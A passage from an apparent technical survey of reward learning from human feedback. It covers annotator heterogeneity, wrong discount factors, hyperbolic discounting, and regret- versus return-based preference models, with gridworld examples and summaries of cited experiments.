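The cases so far assume one true reward behind everyone's choices. When people want different things, their pooled choices may not match any single reward, even if each person follows Bradley-Terry exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates this with three answers to one prompt. To put numbers on such a case, suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, always with a reward gap of 2 between neighbours. Overall, 59 per cent prefer A to B, 59 per cent prefer B to C and 59 per cent prefer C to A. The closest Bradley-Terry fit scores all three equally. For cases like this, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) defines the target as the scores that come closest to the true preferences, and adds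 a correction for the bias in estimating them. This gives the learner a definite target, but those scores may not be what anyone wants.

A reward that fits perfectly can also misrepresent the group. Suppose 90 per cent of people slightly prefer A, with a gap of 0.5, and 10 per cent strongly prefer B, with a gap of 10. On average, B is better by 0.55. But in comparisons the minority can do no more than choose B almost every time, so 56 per cent of the pooled answers favour A, and the learner infers that A is better by 0.24. Similarly, if the same people demonstrate a choice between A and B, 56 per cent of them choose A, even though it is worse on average, and Theorem 3.1 no longer applies. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the reward should reflect average benefit or something closer to a vote.

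The pooled 56 per cent could also mean that everyone slightly prefers A, so it doesn't show which situation the learner is in. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more options.

More annotators don't help if the learner treats lasting differences between them as random noise. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets one answer from each of M sources in each of K rounds. Each source has its own bias, which shifts its answer probabilities from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over all rounds. They construct a case in which a learner that simply pools the answers accumulates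 a performance loss of order ω√K. Their method gives less weight to comparisons where bias could do the most damage. It keeps the loss to order √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, the loss is 5,000 for simple pooling and 100 for the weighted method, ignoring constants. But the guarantee assumes that the learner knows the link function and that the biases are small on average. Here, the average deviation is half a percentage point per question. If each source were off by ten percentage points every time, ω would be 1,000 and would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound would no longer guarantee that the robot improves.

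## A wrong discount factor

Learning from demonstrations requires a discount factor, because every Q-value depends on it. Skalse and Abate note that researchers typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which value produced a person's behaviour. Studies of people don't narrow it down much. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed the economic evidence in 2002 and found estimates of the annual discount rate ranging from −6 per cent to infinity. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Percoco and Nijkamp for the same point.

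The discount rate also depends on the delay. In 1981 Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. These correspond to annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, so no single discount factor fits all three answers.

### No error is small enough to be safe

Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper covers every human model that predicts the same data for any two rewards that differ only by potential shaping with the model's own discount factor. The optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models all have this property. By the theorem, if the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the person uses a different γ₂, the model is not robust to the error, even if the inferred reward only has to have the right optimal policies. The only exceptions are environments where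 actions don't affect what happens next.

At the time, they presumed that a small error in γ would leave the optimal policies similar. Theorem 4 of their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. However close γ₁ and γ₂ are, the worst-case STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is at least 0.5, whichever discount factor one uses to compare them.

The reason is that shaping depends on γ. Shaping with γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each step, which one can split into two parts:

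```
γ₁ Φ(s') − Φ(s)  =  [γ₂ Φ(s') − Φ(s)]  +  (γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s')
```

Adding the whole expression to the reward doesn't change how policies are ranked under γ₁, but under γ₂ this is true only of the part in brackets. The rest is a real reward for entering s', and Φ can be arbitrarily large. The proof sets Φ to X in one state and 0 elsewhere. Under γ₂, this changes a policy's return by (γ₁ − γ₂)X times the discounted number of times it enters that state, plus a constant, the same for all policies. If X is large enough, the ranking of policies depends mainly on how often they enter the state.

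Two owners of the room with the rug both discount by 0.9. One has the usual reward, and the other has the same reward plus shaping with Φ = −300 on the rug. The second owner therefore gets a reward of −274 for a step onto the rug and 310 for the final step from the rug to the goal. The quick route is worth −274 + 0.9 × 310 = 5 to this owner, as it is to the first, and the two owners behave identically.

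A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 therefore infers the same reward for both owners. At that discount factor, the detour is worth 7.54 under both owners' actual rewards, but the quick route across the rug is worth 5.1 under one and 8.1 under the other. The two rewards favour different routes, so the learner must be wrong about at least one owner.

The proof of Theorem 4 uses the same argument with a reward and its negative. These are a distance of 1 apart, so any inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although they describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

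The true worst case is also more serious than 0.5 for a Boltzmann learner, which can fit any behaviour that includes every action. One can choose behaviour from which it infers some reward −S, where S is a pure shaping reward under the person's discount factor but not under the learner's. The person's true reward could include any multiple of S without changing that behaviour. As the multiple grows, the distance approaches 1. (This extension is a derivation, not part of the paper.)

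### Which rewards each result allows

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to the error in γ. This does not contradict Theorem 4, which allows every reward, because their bound assumes that no reward exceeds a fixed size and that a single reward fits the data best. The second assumption excludes any set of candidate rewards in which two differ only by shaping.

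In the room, Φ on the rug has to be below −244 to make the quick route look best if the discount error is 0.01, and below −2,304 if the error is 0.001. A size limit alone rules out both cases if the learner knows that every step is worth between −100 and 100. The limit doesn't protect owners whose real preferences are tiny compared with it, because a modest amount of shaping can then outweigh everything they care about.

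Skalse and Abate consider a stricter limit, where only one transition has any reward. No two such rewards differ by shaping, so Theorem 3.7 no longer applies. They add that the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal. That is true if every action has only one possible outcome, but not if chance is involved.

A wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of the inferred reward, even when that reward is a single unknown number. Suppose a person must choose between a gamble that reaches the goal at once half the time and otherwise never, and a safe route that reaches it on the tenth step. If the person's discount factor is γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.5 times the goal's reward and the safe route 0.39 times, so the person favours the gamble. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 values the safe route at 0.91 times the reward, so it can explain a preference for the gamble only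 by inferring that the person wants to avoid the goal. If the goal's true reward is 10, a Boltzmann learner infers −2.7.

### What a learner makes of impatience

Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.3 in three steps, because the later reward is worth only 0.9³ × 1.3 ≈ 0.95 to them. A learner that wrongly assumes an optimal person with γ = 0.99 concludes that the later reward is below 1/0.99³ ≈ 1.03. If the learner instead assumes Boltzmann choice with the same wrong γ, and sees how often the person chooses each option, it infers a later reward of about 0.98.

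In general, if the earlier reward is fixed, the learner multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by

```
(true γ / assumed γ)^k
```

When the two values of γ are 0.9 and 0.99, this factor is 0.75 after three steps and 0.39 after ten. When they are 0.9 and 0.91, it is 0.97 after three steps and 0.90 after ten. With only two rewards to infer and known delays, a small error in γ causes a small error in the inferred reward, but the error grows with the delay.

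The robot may still behave correctly if it plans with the same wrong discount factor. It then values the later reward at 0.99³ × 0.98 = 0.95, as the person does, and takes the reward of 1. More generally, a Boltzmann learner with an unrestricted reward reproduces the person's advantages under the assumed γ, up to scale. A robot that plans with both the inferred reward and the assumed γ therefore takes the person's best action in every state, as long as the environment stays the same. Theorem 3.7 doesn't contradict this, because it compares the true and inferred rewards under a single discount factor.

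The errors no longer cancel when the delay changes. If both rewards are available immediately, the person takes the option worth 1.3, but the robot values that option at 0.98 and takes the one worth 1. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, similarly find that a learner makes poor inferences when it treats a short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational.

### Comparisons and the length of the clip

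We derive the effect of a wrong γ on comparisons ourselves, because Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount factor cover data that don't change under reward shaping, and comparisons of short segments usually do change.

If each clip lasts one step, the discount factor doesn't appear in the likelihood. People who compare an immediate reward of 1 with an immediate reward of 1.3 reveal the difference of 0.3, whatever γ the learner assumes. The two owners of the room, whose demonstrations were identical, are also easy to tell apart, because one thinks a step onto the rug is 4 worse than a step up and the other thinks it is 274 worse.

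In longer clips, a wrong γ gives later steps the wrong weight. The table shows the last step's true weight as a fraction of the weight the learner assigns to it.

| Steps in the clip | Person 0.9, learner 0.99 | Person 0.98, learner 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

How much this distorts the reward depends on when things happen in the clips. If every pair of clips differs only at the tenth step, all the inferred differences shrink by the same factor, which is no worse than a wrong β. The proportions are wrong only if some features tend to come later than others. For instance, if robots waste fuel at the start of clips and crash at the end, the learner will underestimate how bad crashes are relative to wasted fuel. In the extreme case, where people compare a clip with a reward of 1 at the first step and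 a clip with a reward of 1.3 at the fourth, the learner infers 0.98 for the later reward, as it did from demonstrations.

The earlier bound for comparisons, e × D / κ, covers this error too. If no reward exceeds R_max and clips last n steps, then with β = 1 the average error in the predicted probabilities is at most

```
e  ≤  n (n − 1) R_max |γ − γ*| / 4
```

where γ* is the person's discount factor. Each return is wrong by at most the sum of the errors in its weights, and the logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4. The bound is zero for one-step clips and grows with the square of the clip's length. The corresponding bound for demonstrations depends on the planner's whole horizon instead.

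Clips of different lengths also reveal the mistake. One-step clips determine the reward, and two-step clips then show how much weight people give the second step, which is their discount factor γ. Under the wrong γ, usually no reward fits both kinds of clip, whereas a Boltzmann learner with an unrestricted reward can fit demonstrations with any γ.

The right discount factor for a short video is probably close to 1. Even at Thaler's steepest rate of 345 per cent a year, a two-second delay lowers a reward's value by less than one part in four million. A learner that assumes 0.99 per step would therefore discount too much, and the undiscounted sums used in the 2017 experiments are probably more accurate.

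Even a correct reward doesn't determine what the robot should do, because the robot still needs a discount factor for planning. Suppose it has learned the values 1 and 1.3 from one-step clips and plans with a discount factor of 0.99. It will wait three steps for the 1.3, although the person would take the 1 now. With demonstrations, the two errors cancelled and the robot copied the person's choice. Which outcome is better depends on whether the person wants the robot to respect their impatience or considers it a weakness the robot shouldn't share.

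### When comparisons lose their protection

Comparisons of whole episodes from one starting state can't reveal shaping, nor can comparisons of shorter clips with the same start, end and length.

Any given route from the start to the goal therefore has the same return for both owners of the room under their own discount factor of 0.9, so they would give identical answers about whole routes. Again, a learner that assumes 0.91 cannot tell which owner is answering.

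Theorem 3.7 extends to this case. After proving the lemma behind it, Skalse and Abate note that the argument still works if shaping is restricted to be zero in every starting state, as long as actions can influence some other state. Such shaping does not affect comparisons of whole episodes, so these comparisons have no guarantee if γ is even slightly wrong. Comparisons by regret also lack a guarantee, even with short clips, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged.

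Asking people about both whole episodes and short clips restores some of the protection. Short clips limit how much shaping the inferred reward can contain, and whole episodes show how the parts combine.

### Hyperbolic discounting

So far both the person and the learner discount exponentially, by a constant factor per step. Thaler's figures better fit hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

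*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of a person who plans to exercise at a gym and then changes their mind. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

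The person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home, so they don't buy the membership. Under exponential discounting, all three types of people would act optimally.

A naïve person who chooses noisily with β = 1 buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and, once they have it, exercises 27 per cent of the time. If going home is worth 0, a Boltzmann learner that assumes exponential discounting infers that buying a membership has a reward of +1 in itself, and that exercise and its benefits together are worth −1. It infers the same values whatever γ it assumes.

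Knowing the correct human model doesn't resolve the problem. Under the naïve hyperbolic model, someone who really enjoys buying memberships (+1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards (0) behaves exactly like the person who wants to get fit but keeps putting it off. A robot planning for them with γ = 0.9 should make the person who wants to get fit exercise, for a return of 8.9, and let the other go home, but it can't tell from demonstrations in this environment which of them it is helping.

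Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their Theorem 9 covers all three types of person in almost every environment with a bounded number of steps. Unless the person's discount function weights the second step exactly γ times as much as the first, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. The result assumes infinite data and a correct human model.

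They leave a wrong discount function to future work, but a lemma in their 2023 paper settles part of the question. According to the lemma, no model can be robust to a person whose behaviour doesn't determine what the user needs to know. Together with Theorem 9, this implies that, apart from the exception for the second step, no human model, exponential or otherwise, can guarantee the right optimal policies under γ when the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically.

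Guarantees of this kind allow for every possible reward, so a learner that considers fewer rewards may still do well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into the human model. In the gym example, such a model would give the right answer if the learner considered only rewards in which nobody enjoys paying for memberships.

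Short comparisons could supply that knowledge (this is also a derivation). With β = 1 and clips that each show only that one step, the person who wants to get fit prefers buying a membership to going home 27 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the person who likes memberships.

Longer clips can reveal that someone discounts hyperbolically, if viewers count delays from the start of each clip. The would-be athlete prefers "buy, exercise, enjoy" to "buy, go home" 88 per cent of the time. With the purchase removed from both clips, they prefer exercise only 27 per cent of the time. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because removing a shared first step only divides the difference in return by γ. These two comparisons therefore rule out every exponential model that uses returns, whatever the reward. If viewers instead judge the events as though they had already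 happened, they may not discount at all, in which case they will prefer exercise in both comparisons.

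## Judging by regret when the learner assumes return

A clip's return includes only the rewards inside it, but a viewer may also care about where the robot ends up. Suppose the robot in the room with the rug is in the middle of the top row. In one clip it steps right, towards the goal, and in another it steps left, back the way it came. Both clips have a return of 0, so the usual model predicts that people choose each half the time, though most people would presumably prefer the first.

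*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare clips by regret instead. This regret model keeps the logistic curve of the usual return model but replaces the return of each clip with its negative regret:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (regret(B) − regret(A))))

regret(A) = Σ_t γᵗ (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t))
```

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one move lowers the best achievable return. In the example, the step right has a regret of 0 and the step left has a regret of 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. With β = 1, the regret model therefore predicts that 85 per cent of people prefer the step right.

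If chance plays no part, the values of the states in between cancel:

```
regret(A) = V(start of A) − G(A) − γⁿ V(end of A)
```

Judging a segment of behaviour by regret therefore means taking its return, adding the value of the state where it ends, and subtracting the value of the state where it starts. The two models can rank the same pair of segments in opposite orders. For example, a car that speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet has a higher return than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, but it also has a higher regret.

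Return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A winning lottery ticket has a high return, but buying it was still a bad decision, and regret excludes the luck. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore distinguish a third model, the change in expected return, which includes luck as well as the values of the start and end states. All three models make the same predictions for whole episodes that begin in the same state and involve no chance.

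### Fifty people and a delivery van

The 2022 experiment tested which model people follow, using a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode.

The experimenters recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and taught them the rewards as dollar amounts. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The experimenters then dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

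Since the experimenters knew the true reward, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair. They fitted only the scale of the reward and tested the predictions on held-out answers.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Free weights on start value, return and end value | 0.548 | 0.58 |

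(The last column is the exponential of the negative loss.) Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. The experimenters deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference would probably be smaller for randomly chosen clips.

A second test doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The free weights in the last row of the table also support this. If return has a weight of 1, the end value has a weight of 0.94, close to the 1 that the regret model requires, but the start value has a weight of −0.53, only about half the required −1.

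The experimenters then hid the true reward and had a learner infer it from the answers as a weighted sum of six features. With 181 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or 36 answers, the regret model did so more often, and the difference was significant in a paired test (p = 0.007 and 0.003). With 18 answers, the difference was not significant. The experimenters also tried the inferred rewards on 100 other maps. With about 90 or 360 answers, the return model failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as the regret model, but with several other numbers of answers the two did about equally well.

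The return model's result depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the experimenters collected to add clips that end early. Without those clips, the model scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, because the remaining data could not rule out a constant added to every reward, and such a constant can change which behavior is best when the length of the task varies. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same comparisons.

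Regret-based answers also contain more information about which actions are best. The paper proves that they identify all the optimal policies even if people never make a mistake, because the clips with zero regret rank highest and contain only optimal moves. In simulations on 100 random maps, each model learned from answers that followed it exactly. With 30 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal performance on 83 maps and the return model on 73. With 3,000 answers, the figures were 96 and 91.

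### What a learner infers if it mistakes regret for return

If people judge by regret and the learner assumes return, the learner looks for a reward whose sum over each clip matches the person's score. The person's score for a clip is the discounted sum of the advantages of its moves. A learner with an unrestricted reward can therefore match it exactly by taking the advantage of each move to be its reward. Written out, the advantage is

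```
Q(s, a) − V(s)  =  expected value of  [ R(s, a, s') + γ V(s') − V(s) ]
```

The bracket contains the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V, which is allowed because V is zero where episodes end. Taking the expected value over next states is an S'-redistribution. By Lemma 2.2, the return model tolerates this error, so the learned reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) proves only that the optimal policies stay the same.

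In the room, the inferred reward looks nothing like the true one:

| Move | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, up | 0 | 0 |
| From the start, onto the rug | −4 | −2.29 |
| From the top middle, onto the rug | −4 | −4 |
| From the top middle, back to the left | 0 | −1.71 |
| From the rug or the top right, to the goal | 10 | 0 |

The goal seems to be worth nothing, and the rug has two different penalties. But the detour now has a return of 0, the quick route −2.29 and the slow route −3.24. Each is exactly 7.29 below the true return, so the order of the routes and the differences between their returns stay the same.

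This works only in the environment that people had in mind when they answered. Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of the top row, and a robot that pushes against it stays where it is. If the inferred reward depends only on the square and the direction, pushing right from the top left corner still scores 0. The robot can push forever for a total of 0, while crossing the rug loses 2.29. It will therefore never reach the goal, although crossing has a true return of 5.

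A restricted reward causes a different problem. If the reward can depend only on the rug and the goal, it scores the steps left and right in the top row equally, so the return model predicts an even split where 85 per cent of people prefer the step right. No reward of this kind fits those answers, so the learner picks the closest one. The delivery game had the same problem because its six features couldn't express how promising each square was, but the return model still did well there once it had enough answers.

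### People who follow neither model exactly

Pure return and pure regret are both harmless for a learner that assumes return, so one might expect anything in between to be harmless too. It isn't (this is a derivation, not a result from the papers). Suppose viewers of the room use the weights from the delivery game:

```
score = G + 0.94 γⁿ V(end) − 0.53 V(start)
```

If people compare one-step clips from different squares, the learner can fit their answers perfectly. The inferred reward is the true one, plus harmless shaping with Φ = 0.94 V, plus a bonus of 0.41 V(s) for every step the robot takes from square s. The bonus is highest beside the goal and stops when the episode ends. Without the shaping, a robot in the top right corner gets an inferred return of 14.1 if it enters the goal and 39 if it paces along the top row forever.

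The problem comes from the unequal weights on the start and the end. An experimenter can remove it by showing only pairs of clips that start in the same square, because the deduction for the start then cancels. If the clips also vary in length, the learner recovers the true reward with shaping of 0.94 V, which preserves the ordering.

### Approximate advantages

With limited data, the learner can only estimate the advantages. Knox and colleagues compare two ways to use this estimate. The robot can treat it as a reward and plan with it, as a learner that assumes return would, or it can act greedily, taking the move with the highest estimated advantage in each state without planning.

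The two methods choose the same moves if the highest estimate in every state is exactly 0, because the best achievable total is then 0 whatever discount factor the planner uses. The experimenters shifted the estimates to meet this condition in 90 small gridworlds and found no difference between the methods.

Without such a shift, small errors can add up along a loop, a path that returns to the state where it started. With exact advantages, no loop has a positive total. If errors make one positive, a planner that doesn't discount will go round it forever. If all loops are negative, the planner will end the episode if it can, even in a task where continuing forever is best. The greedy method doesn't sum the estimates, so it doesn't have this bias, although it can still pick the wrong move if the estimates rank the moves incorrectly.

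The experimenters used this to predict which method would do better, then checked the prediction in 1,080 runs with simulated people who judged by regret. The methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal. But the prediction requires knowing the total of the best loop, and the experimenters haven't worked out what determines that total.

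Letting some clips run past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step, partly corrects the bias. This moved the highest estimates much closer to 0, and planning worked far better with it. Knox and colleagues warn that learners still often acquire an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

One benefit of planning with the estimate instead of the true reward is that the agent gets immediate feedback on how good each move was. In 100 gridworlds, an agent learned faster by trial and error with advantages estimated from 100,000 comparisons than with the true reward. But a robot that acts greedily doesn't need trial and error.

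Developers of language models often act greedily without describing it that way. They ask people to compare single replies, fit a score under the return model, and train the language model to give replies with high scores, ignoring how the conversation continues. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is hard to justify. If people judge by regret, the score is an advantage that already accounts for later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. Knox and colleagues prefer this second reading because it needs fewer odd assumptions. It is only an interpretation, because the procedure is the same under both readings and they don't test whether raters think about later turns.

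### Mistaking return for regret

The opposite mistake, assuming regret when people judge by return, is more dangerous because the regret model usually can't reproduce return scores, whereas the return model can reproduce regret scores exactly. The best move in every state has an advantage of 0 by definition, so the regret model can't score one state's best move higher than another's. In the room, a return learner can set twelve scores freely, one for each move, while a regret learner can set only seven, because one move in each of the five squares must score 0.

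Suppose a robot collects balls in a hall and a garden. Each step it stays in the hall earns 1, each step it stays in the garden earns 3, and moving between them earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a robot in the hall should go to the garden and stay there, which gives a return of 27. Staying in the hall forever gives only 10.

People who compare one-step clips by return, with β = 1, prefer staying in the hall to leaving it 73 per cent of the time, because the clip ends before the garden's reward arrives. A learner that assumes regret infers that staying is the best move in the hall and that leaving has a regret of 1, so the robot stays there.

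The regret model perfectly fits people's comparisons of moves made in the same place, so its error shows only when they compare moves made in different places. People prefer staying in the garden to staying in the hall 88 per cent of the time, but the regret model predicts 50 per cent because it treats both as best moves. People are indifferent between leaving the hall and leaving the garden, since both earn 0, but the gaps of 1 and 3 inferred within each place imply an 88 per cent preference for leaving the hall. No reward fits all these answers. If people compare all six pairs equally often, the closest fit gives 0 to both ways of staying and −1.7 to both ways of leaving, so the robot still stays in the hall.

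A learner that assumes return would recover the rewards of 1, 3 and 0 from the same answers and send the robot to the garden. If people had judged by regret, this learner would have recovered the advantages instead of the rewards, but it would still have sent the robot to the garden. With exact data and an unrestricted reward, assuming return gives the right policy whether people judge by return or by regret.

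The opposite mistake, assuming regret when people judge by return, is less harmful with longer clips. Three steps in the hall have a return of 2.71, while a step to the garden followed by two steps there has a return of 5.13. People who judge by return prefer the second clip 92 per cent of the time, so even a learner that assumes regret can infer that leaving the hall was a good choice.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* supports this asymmetry with simulations on 100 random maps. Each model did best on answers generated by that same model, but assuming return when the answers were based on regret worked better than assuming regret when they were based on return. The paper suggests that the regret model may be more sensitive to errors in the human model, but does not treat this as a worry because people don't seem to judge by return. Unlike a return learner, a regret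 learner also needs the right discount factor even when clips are one step long.

### Learning a policy directly from regret

To predict even one answer with the regret model, the learner needs the optimal values for its current guess at the reward, and these change with every new guess. In the delivery game, the experimenters approximated them from policies they had computed in advance, but this would be hard in a complex task.

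Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the calculation by assuming that optimal behaviour includes a bonus for unpredictability, as in the maximum causal entropy model. The advantage of a move is then α log π(a | s), where π is the optimal policy and α is the weight of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model gives

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

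S(A) = Σ_t γᵗ α log π(a_t | s_t)
```

The only unknown is the policy, which the learner adjusts to predict people's answers as well as possible. The method needs no reward function, planner or trial and error. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the optimal policy if people judge by this kind of regret and the data are unlimited. They also prove that any policy it finds is optimal for some reward. The policy's action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the learner can't add a constant to every score.

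On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the method matched earlier approaches that learn a reward first, and it ran 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of the six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still presents the method, with its regret model, as a solution to the problems of learning a reward first.

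With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that often take moves absent from the data. A more basic weakness is that the method relies entirely on the regret model. If people compare one-step clips of the hall and the garden by return, and only within the same place, the learned policy with α = 1 stays in the hall 73 per cent of the time. The method produces no reward to inspect and has no planning step that could correct the mistake.

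The bonus for unpredictability also lowers a good move's score when another move is equally good. If two moves in a state are equally good and all others are far worse, each of the two has a probability of one half and a score of −0.69 α. The only good move in a state scores close to 0. With α = 1, the model therefore predicts that people prefer a clip of the only good move to a clip of one of two equally good moves by two to one. It seems unlikely that people do this, though the effect is small when α is small.

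### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the model instead of adapting the model to people. They used the delivery game again to compare several interventions. Each intervention had one group steered towards return, one towards regret and a control group.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen displayed the return or the regret of each clip while people chose. This isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In the second experiment, the experimenters taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice pairs. A follow-up gave the same training but then switched to a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. In another experiment, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do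 you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These later experiments had nine or ten people in each group.

The table shows how often people chose the clip with the higher return or the lower regret, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | Agreement with return | Agreement with regret |
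|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All four interventions moved people significantly towards return. Only two of them, displaying the quantity and training in the same game, moved people significantly towards regret. People who trained on regret and then switched games found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation than those trained on return, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to improve, since the control group already agreed with regret 73 per cent of the time.

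A last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return differed. Neither of the two new questions significantly moved people towards the model it was meant to encourage. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage judging by change in expected return, but it significantly moved people towards regret.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the hundreds of answers in most of these groups came from about ten people. The experimenters also replaced anyone who failed the comprehension checks. In the training experiment they replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

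The control groups provide four further tests of which model people follow when nobody steers them, and regret matched more of their answers than return did in all four. The cleanest test is the training experiment, whose control group had seen only the running score, which is the return. Regret still matched 69 per cent of their answers, while return matched 54 per cent. People trained on regret also reported agreeing with their rule more often than those trained on return, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. All of this evidence comes from small grid games with rewards that the experimenters had taught, and from an overlapping group of researchers.

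Getting people to follow the assumed model usually improved the inferred reward, but not always. People trained on return followed the return model much more closely than the control group did, yet the return learner inferred worse rewards from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what return-based answers can reveal. That fits the derivation above. The control group's answers leaned towards regret, so they contained information about what happens after the clip, which a return learner can use even though its model doesn't account for it. Training people to ignore what happens after the clip removes that information from their answers.

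They suggest it may be best to collect both kinds of answer on purpose. In the lottery example, people who judge by return reveal that winning is better than losing, and people who judge by regret reveal that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

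## Assumed optimality and systematic mistakes

If a learner assumes that the owner of the room with the rug is optimal, one absent-minded step onto the rug from the starting position permanently rules out the true penalty of 4. With the goal worth 10, only penalties of up to 1.71 remain. If the owner takes the detour the next day, only a penalty of exactly 1.71 makes both routes optimal. If they later step down onto the rug from the middle of the top row, the only reward of this kind that fits all three choices assigns zero to both the rug and the goal.

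When a learner assumes that a noisy person is optimal, more demonstrations make its inference worse. The person eventually tries every move in every square of a grid, and every move is optimal only under rewards that make all policies equally good. Skalse and Abate's finding that the optimality model tolerates no error therefore matters in practice. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around grids and measured how much of the best possible reward a robot obtained by optimising the inferred one. When the learner assumed optimality, the robot obtained 87 per cent if the person was optimal and 8.5 per cent if the person followed the Boltzmann model.

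### Majority verdicts

Comparisons are just as fragile if the learner assumes that every answer is correct. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and answer ten different questions once each, there is a 3 per cent chance that all ten answers are right. But an experimenter can ask each question several times and keep the majority answer. If mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is right 84 per cent of the time and the majority of 15 is right 95 per cent of the time. With enough answers, the learner can safely treat the majority answer as error-free.

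The same method works for demonstrations in principle, because a Boltzmann demonstrator's most common action in each state is the best one. It is harder to use because the demonstrator decides which states recur. Using whole paths instead of single actions does not solve this, because someone who gets each move right 90 per cent of the time makes 20 moves without an error only 12 per cent of the time.

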